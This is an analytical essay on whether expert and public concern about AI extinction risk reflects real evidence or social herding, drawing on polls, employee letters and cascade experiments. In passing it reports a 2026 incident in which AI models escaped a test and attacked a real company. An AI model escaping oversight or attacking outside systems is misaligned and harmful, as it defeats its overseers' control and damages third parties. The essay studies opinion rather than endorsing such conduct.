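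The June 2024 letter is better evidence. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies to let staff raise concerns about risk without retaliation. Six of them withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Those four clearly expected to be punished for speaking openly. But they may have feared being punished for criticising their employer, and an engineer could fear that while feeling free to discuss extinction with colleagues.

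Coxon made the most direct claim in September 2026. He wrote that executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press "to sound sensible". In the fuller text printed by International Business Times, he added, "I hear the same people express fear privately". If he is right, their public statements understate their concern, as the third engineer's do.

This is one man's report of conversations that nobody else can check. He named no one, and he was answering the charge that the warnings are marketing, so it helped his case to say that people were more afraid in private than in public. But he had worked at two of the companies and was in a position to hear such things. Several former colleagues also chose to back his broader warning in public.

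At least one senior figure was speaking bluntly in public by then. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes an essay in which Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He may have been one of the people Coxon had in mind and had since begun to say publicly what he thought privately, or he may never have hidden his views.

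Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, published filmed interviews with twelve people who work or have worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the chance of extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said it was at least 10% and called that absurdly high. Nanda was also the only current employee to sign the June 2024 letter by name, so his public concern dates back at least that far.

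Palisade admits that the twelve people interviewed in the series are not a representative sample. It found them through its own contacts, those who agreed mostly had something to say, and safety teams were overrepresented. At the time, it had released 12 of the 22 interviews it had recorded. Less worried people may be among the other ten, or among those who did not agree to an interview. The series shows that serious concern exists inside the companies, but not how common it is.

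Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind raised the commercial objection and told viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her. If companies encourage talk of extinction because it makes their products sound powerful, their staff should sound more worried in public than they are in private. Coxon's testimony and the anonymous signatures suggest the opposite. But a company can benefit from alarm about AI in general and still be hurt by alarm about its own conduct, so an employee might exaggerate worries about AI while hiding worries about the company.

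### Whether doubters now keep quiet

The pressure could have reversed since 2024. A lab employee who thinks the danger is negligible now has a chief executive who calls for a slower pace and colleagues who signed a letter about losing control of AI. She may keep her low estimate of the risk to herself to avoid an argument.

The most visible doubters are not in her position. LeCun, whom TVW describes as Meta's former chief AI scientist, says openly that the risk of an AI takeover is overblown and that centralised control of AI is the greater danger. His reputation protects him, and he no longer works for a company whose staff have signed the letter. Academics also seem free to disagree. In November 2026, the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. Some called the evidence for it very weak, and others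 said nobody knew enough to give a number, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*.

The most worried answers in that poll, between 60% and 80%, came from three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg. Three colleagues whose answers are so far from everyone else's have probably influenced each other or read the same things, though nothing suggests that any of them is insincere.

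Employees may hide different opinions at different companies. Coxon wrote that at Anthropic "the stakes are well-understood", while many people at OpenAI had not taken them in. If he is right, an engineer who doubts the danger would feel more out of place at Anthropic, and one who fears it would have felt more out of place at OpenAI, at least until this summer.

Nobody has come forward to say that they pretended to be worried, but this is weaker evidence of sincerity than it sounds, because people are less likely to reveal feigned concern than hidden concern. A researcher who says she was secretly afraid gives reporters a story, unlike one who says she was secretly relaxed. The relaxed researcher would also have to admit that she had misled people, whereas someone who hid her fear can say that the company made her do it. The available testimony would therefore lean towards hidden concern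 even if feigned concern were equally common.

### How to measure what people hide

Psychologists and political scientists use the *list experiment* when they expect people to lie even in an anonymous survey. The researcher randomly splits respondents into two groups. People in the first group see four harmless statements, such as "I cycle to work" and "I have changed teams this year", and report how many are true of them without saying which. The second group sees the same four plus a fifth, such as "I think AI is very unlikely to cause human extinction". If someone in the second group answers "three", nobody can tell whether the fifth statement is one of the three.

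If the first group averages 1.8 and the second 2.2, about 40% of the staff agree with the fifth statement. If only 25% agree when asked openly, about 15% hold the view and conceal it. The same list with a statement of strong concern would detect people like the third engineer.

The secrecy makes the method imprecise, because the harmless statements add noise. If the answers in each group have a standard deviation of 1, two groups of 500 give an estimate accurate to within about 12 percentage points, while two groups of 50 give one accurate only to within about 39, which is too imprecise to be useful. One laboratory's safety team is therefore far too small, but the 1,171 people who signed the July letter would be enough if most of them replied. A fifth statement reading "I signed mainly because colleagues had" would measure copying directly.

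A second method is to ask people to guess what their peers think. The 2022 NLP Community Metasurvey asked researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI concerned with human language, for their own opinions and for estimates of how many colleagues shared them. They greatly overestimated how many believed that larger models would solve practically any important problem in the field. This view was common in public discussion and had come to look like the majority view, although most respondents privately rejected it.

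A revealing case would be a company where 30% of staff privately put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%, but staff guessed on average that only 10% did. The doubters would overestimate how alone they were and have good reason to keep quiet. In a pure information cascade, people say what they believe, so their guesses about others' stated opinions should be roughly right. But wrong guesses don't prove that anyone is hiding an opinion, because worried people may simply post more than doubters do.

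AI Impacts tried a limited version of this in its 2023 survey, asking 671 researchers how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when machines would outperform people at every task (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024, preprint). Only 10% said a lot, 46% said a moderate amount and 44% said not much. The answers don't show whether respondents thought their colleagues expected progress sooner or later than they did. Asking respondents to estimate the typical researcher's probability of extinction would show whether they thought their colleagues were more or less worried than they were, and AI Impacts could compare those estimates with the actual median from the same survey.

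Neither method would identify the first engineer, since she has nothing to hide. To find her, researchers would have to ask for both her independent impression and her all-things-considered belief. If laboratory staff averaged 2% on the first and 10% on the second, most of their concern would come from one another. But people forget where their beliefs came from. Someone who adopted a colleague's view three years ago and has repeated it often since may honestly report it as her independent impression.

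New employees are the best people to ask. A laboratory could record each new employee's estimate of AI risk on her first day, before she has met her team, and again after a year. Everyone would see much the same models and incidents during that year, but some would join very worried teams and others would not. If the laboratory assigned people with similar first estimates to teams at random, and their second estimates moved towards those of their teams, colleagues must have influenced them. Asking what had changed their minds would then help show whether they had picked up new evidence from those colleagues or only their conclusions.

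## Whether concern gives way to small shocks

If a laboratory won't assign its new employees at random, an analyst can still observe how people respond to news that contradicts the majority view. In a rational cascade, one contrary public signal that is as informative as a single person's own evidence has about a 24% chance of reversing the majority view. The same signal should barely change a consensus based on many separate pieces of evidence.

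To test whether concern gives way to small shocks, a researcher needs one that is public, dated and contrary to the concern, and the same measure of opinion before and after it. Withdrawn signatures are a poor measure because in the cascade model each person acts once and never reverses the decision. The cascade breaks when the next person refuses to follow it. Nobody can see who refuses to sign a letter, so the remaining measures are new endorsers and repeated surveys.

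Even with perfect data, this test provides limited evidence. If a cascade faces five such shocks in a row, the chance that the crowd ends up on the same side after every one is 0.76^5, or about 25%. A consensus based on convergent evidence would almost certainly hold, so if the consensus holds through all five, that result favours convergent evidence over a cascade by only about 4 to 1. If only two of the five shocks were relevant to the claim, the ratio is 1.7 to 1.

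### Cascades that break and re-form

Anderson and Holt's urn experiment stopped after six people, too few to show what happens to a cascade later. Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues (2007), in *Self-Correcting Information Cascades*, ran it with 20 or 40 people. The working-paper version gives the details. Students at Caltech and UCLA followed much the same procedure on computer screens, with nine balls in each urn. The majority colour had five of the nine balls in some sessions and six in others, so a single draw pointed to the right urn 56% or 67% of the time. Students earned a dollar for a right guess and ten cents for a wrong one.

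In theory, a cascade should start within the first few guesses and last to the end. At least one started in all 322 sequences, but it lasted to the end in only 17 of the 206 sequences with 20 people and 8 of the 116 with 40. With 40 people and the weaker signals, sequences averaged between seven and eight cascades, each lasting about two guesses. With 40 people and the stronger signals, they averaged about four, each lasting nearly eight guesses.

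These cascades broke without any outside news. In 84% of cases, the person who broke one had drawn a ball of the other colour and trusted it over the crowd. Goeree and colleagues' preferred model fits the data best when each person counts her own draw as about two and a half draws.

When a wrong cascade broke, the group's next cascade was right about 21% of the time, whereas a right cascade that broke was followed by a wrong one less than 6% of the time. Breaks therefore tended to move groups towards the truth, but slowly, because most wrong cascades re-formed on the same answer.

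If concern about AI were a cascade of this kind, it should have broken many times since 2023 without any news to prompt it, whenever someone with contrary evidence gave an opinion. Most of those breaks would have been brief, though, and a cascade that broke in February and re-formed by May would not show up in a yearly survey. The students also had no colleagues to disappoint, and they learned the right answer after every round.

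### Five pieces of contrary news

Few pollsters have asked the same question about AI for long, so most surveys give only a snapshot, as Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs* points out. The most useful exception is a question about how concerned Americans are that AI will cause the end of the human race. YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults this question in early April of that year, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. An earlier question in the same survey had mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity", which could have alarmed people, but the result was much the same when YouGov asked a modified version later that month.

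Other pollsters have repeated broader questions. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI and its impact* (2026) covers six years of responses on whether people are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Quinnipiac University asks whether AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives. The answers also reflect worries about jobs, schools and electricity bills, so they are weak evidence of how much people worry about extinction.

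| Shock | What it bore on | Repeated question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse of FTX, November 2022 | The character of a funder | More concerned than excited (Pew) | 37% in 2021 | 52% in 2023 |
| OpenAI board crisis, November 2023 | The judgement of one company's directors | AI will end the human race (YouGov) | 46% in April 2023 | 43% during the crisis, 36% a year later |
| Turn in US policy, early 2025 | Official support for safety rules | AI will end the human race (YouGov) | 36% in December 2024 | 37% in March 2025 |
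| "AI as Normal Technology", April 2025 | The argument for concern | AI will end the human race (YouGov) | 37% in March 2025 | 43% in June 2025 |
| Muted reception of GPT-5, August 2025 | The pace of progress | More harm than good (Quinnipiac) | 44% in April 2025 | 55% in March 2026 |

FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had become a major donor to work on AI risk. Its bankruptcy left that work with less money and respectability, but nobody learned anything about AI from it. In the basic model, proof that Ann took a bribe would weaken the cascade as much as a contrary signal, because it would remove one of the only two informative endorsements, while proof that the fiftieth endorser took one would have no effect. Bankman-Fried spoke up long after Good, Yudkowsky and Bostrom, so even if concern about AI risk was a cascade, his disgrace should not have broken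 it.

FTX's collapse is a slightly better test of whether people were voicing concern because of money. A large source of grants disappeared, yet the first burst of endorsements began four months later. But other donors remained. OpenAI also released ChatGPT within three weeks of the bankruptcy, which makes the polls almost useless for judging FTX's effect. Researchers' median estimate of the risk was 5% both before and after.

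The OpenAI crisis began on 17 November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman. Within five days he was on his way back, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving. Many people took this as a defeat for the safety-minded. YouGov (2023) asked its question on the 20th, during the crisis, and found that 43% were concerned. That was three points lower than in April, and chance alone could produce a difference of about two. The drop could also have come at any time in those seven months. They included Hinton's departure from Google and the statement on extinction, which should have raised the figure if the public had been following famous endorsers.

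A year later the figure had fallen to 36%, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI*. Whatever reduced public concern did not lower researchers' estimates, which rose slightly over roughly the same period.

The change in US policy was closer to a pure contrary endorsement. On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI. In February, Vice-President Vance told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. Neither man offered new evidence about what AI systems would do. The share of Americans worried about AI ending the human race did not change.

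### Opposite movements that cancel out

Overall concern on Pew's broader question hardly changed, from 51% in August 2024 to 50% in June 2025, but the average hid large, opposing shifts among political groups (Pew Research Center, 2026). Over the same period, concern fell from 55% to 50% among Republicans and rose from 46% to 51% among Democrats. Between 2023 and 2026, it rose from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans, while hardly changing among more moderate people in both parties.

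Both parties could see the same models and the same incidents, so the split looks like people following their own party or reacting against the other. It is some of the better polling evidence of social influence, though it comes from asking the public a vague question. The policy turn can't have started the split, since Republican concern had already fallen four points between 2023 and 2024.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern about extinction rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and 2026, while among conservatives it went from 45% to 44%. Liberals may also have had a reason to worry more that doesn't involve copying others, since someone who thinks regulation makes AI safer should become more worried when the government removes it.

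### The two shocks that bore on the claim

In the essay "AI as Normal Technology", the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI would change society over decades, as electricity did, and that people could remain in control of it. It was the only one of the five shocks to challenge the argument for concern directly. If researchers shared a belief because they had all accepted one argument, a good rebuttal should have changed many of their minds at once.

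Public concern rose instead. According to YouGov (2025), the share worried about the end of the human race rose from 37% in March to 43% in June, and the share who expected AI's effects on society to be negative rose from 41% in April to 47% in June. The June survey had a margin of error of about four points, so these rises are only a little larger than chance could explain. Few respondents can have read the essay, also, and an essay is public evidence only for people who know about it. The scenario *AI 2027*, which made the opposite case, came out the same month as the essay.

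The release of GPT-5 is the best test in principle. OpenAI released the model in August 2025 after a long build-up, and many users found it only a modest improvement. Hinton and Bengio had become more worried because AI was progressing faster than they expected, so a disappointing model gave people like them a reason to worry less. An ideal survey would have asked them for their risk estimates in July and again in September.

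The available polls are much less sensitive to short-term changes. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) reported that Quinnipiac's "more harm than good" figure was 55% in March 2026, up 11 points in a year. Gallup (2026) asks a similar question about AI in general, and its figure fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. There was therefore no lasting drop in public concern after GPT-5, but a brief one in the autumn of 2025 could have come and gone between these surveys.

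The gap is worse among researchers, because AI Impacts ran its latest survey in December 2024, before all three shocks of 2025. As a result, there is the least evidence about how specialists responded to the two shocks that bore most directly on the claim. Even the modest ratio of 1.7 to 1 assumes that the analyst could have seen a reversal if one had happened.

### People who changed their minds back

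People seldom take back a public warning, because doing so is embarrassing. Hinton, Amodei, Musk, Altman and Christiano had all voiced concern by the end of 2023 and were still voicing it in September 2026, after all five shocks. But reporters quoted them because they were worried, so an engineer who signed a letter in 2023 and quietly lost interest after GPT-5 would not have been in the news.

Altman came close to publicly reversing his position on AI policy. In May 2023 he suggested to a US Senate committee that the government should license the most powerful models. Two years later, under a new administration, he told senators that requiring approval before release would be disastrous. By July 2026 he wanted an international watchdog. A chief executive has many reasons to change what he tells senators, so Altman's testimony is a poor guide to whether he had become less worried about extinction.

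The clearest downward revisions on record come from the 2023 forecasting collaboration, where some concerned participants became less worried because concern had spread. In a cascade, that spread would have made them more worried.

### Losing attention without losing believers

According to a Bloomberg account carried by Insider.gr, people who predicted catastrophe seemed to be losing the argument for most of the two years before summer 2026. If their audience had also stopped believing them, this would look like a cascade that had broken.

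The polls don't fit that story well. YouGov's figure for extinction fell seven points to 36% by December 2024, its lowest recorded point. That was the largest fall in the series, and most of the interval contained none of the five shocks. Public worry may have faded as people heard less about the risk, as Kuran and Sunstein's availability cascade would predict. It is harder to explain in the same way why the figure was back at 43% by June 2025, a year before the incidents that returned the subject to the headlines.

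People can believe AI is dangerous and still pay it little attention. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters that ended six weeks before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. About 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a blog post, reports that the largest protest specifically about AI safety, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people. Concern would have seemed almost nonexistent if measured by marches, headlines or election issues.

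### The jump that is hard to find

The July break-in was strong evidence about loss of control, because models had escaped a test and attacked a real company. A large rise in concern afterwards would have been proportionate to that evidence, so it would not have shown that concern was fragile.

Concern did not rise on the question that allows the cleanest comparison. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put "more harm than good" at 53% on 30 September, against 55% in March. The break-in, Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay all came between those dates. But the question is about daily life, which people may not connect with an escaped test model.

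Quinnipiac also found that 73% were concerned that future AI might threaten human survival, but gave no earlier figure for comparison. In a POLITICO poll from mid-September, described in The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one.

The POLITICO result doesn't establish that September moved public belief, although SmarterArticles treats it as proof. SmarterArticles mentions an October 2025 survey in which 53% thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity. The September total of 63% is higher, but it includes people who saw only a moderate risk. Counting only those who saw a significant risk or thought the outcome almost certain, the September figure is 37%, which is lower than October's. Jain's 27% and October's 53% also differ by 26 points, even though both surveys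 came before the break-in, so differences in wording and sample can easily exceed the effect of an incident.

The 19-point rise among liberals on YouGov's repeated question is real, but most of it probably came before July too. In its survey of 22 to 28 June, Pew had already found an 18-point rise among liberal Democrats on a broader question.

Specialists did respond, with more than a thousand signatures and several calls for slower development, but their stated probabilities moved much less, as far as anyone can tell. This doesn't show whether their concern was fragile, because evidence for a claim can't break a cascade of people who already endorse it. It could break a cascade of unconcern, in which people stayed calm because others were calm. But a shock as large as the break-in would also have alarmed people who had good reasons to be calm, so we can't tell from the burst that followed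 whether the earlier calm was a cascade or well founded.

Coxon's resignation is closer to a small shock. He added little that outsiders could check, yet his posts drew wide attention, passing 100 million views. Quinnipiac's repeated measure of opinion hardly moved.

### How far opinion ought to move

Well-founded opinion also changes when the evidence does, so the size of the response matters only relative to the size of the shock. A contrary signal with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 should divide a rational person's odds by 1.5, whatever those odds are based on. A researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% would then lower it to about 7%.

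An analyst can't detect a cascade just by checking whether stated probabilities fall after contrary evidence, because the odds should fall by the same proportion whether or not people are in a cascade. Fragility appears in acts, because people in a cascade are close to the point where they would act differently. These acts include signing a statement and telling a pollster that one is "concerned".

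Probabilities can still reveal an overreaction. If researchers lowered their estimates from 10% to 2% after one disappointing model, their odds would have fallen by a factor of more than five. That would mean either that the model was much stronger evidence than 1.5 to 1 or that they were counting one another's reactions as further evidence. A small reaction is harder to interpret. Someone who already expected models to escape from tests should barely change her estimate when one does, and Hinton's figures might have held steady in the summer of 2026 only because he already expected this.

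Concern persisted through the five shocks, which counts somewhat against a rational cascade. But naive herding and fear of colleagues' disapproval would also keep concern steady, so its persistence doesn't favour convergent evidence over either of these explanations.

A better test would define the size of the shock before it arrives. A month before a major model release, researchers could ask panelists how each possible result would change their estimates of AI risk, then ask for the estimates again a week after the release and six months later. If the estimates changed in the first week about as much as the panelists had predicted, then kept changing in the same direction with no further news, the later change would probably have come from people influencing one another.
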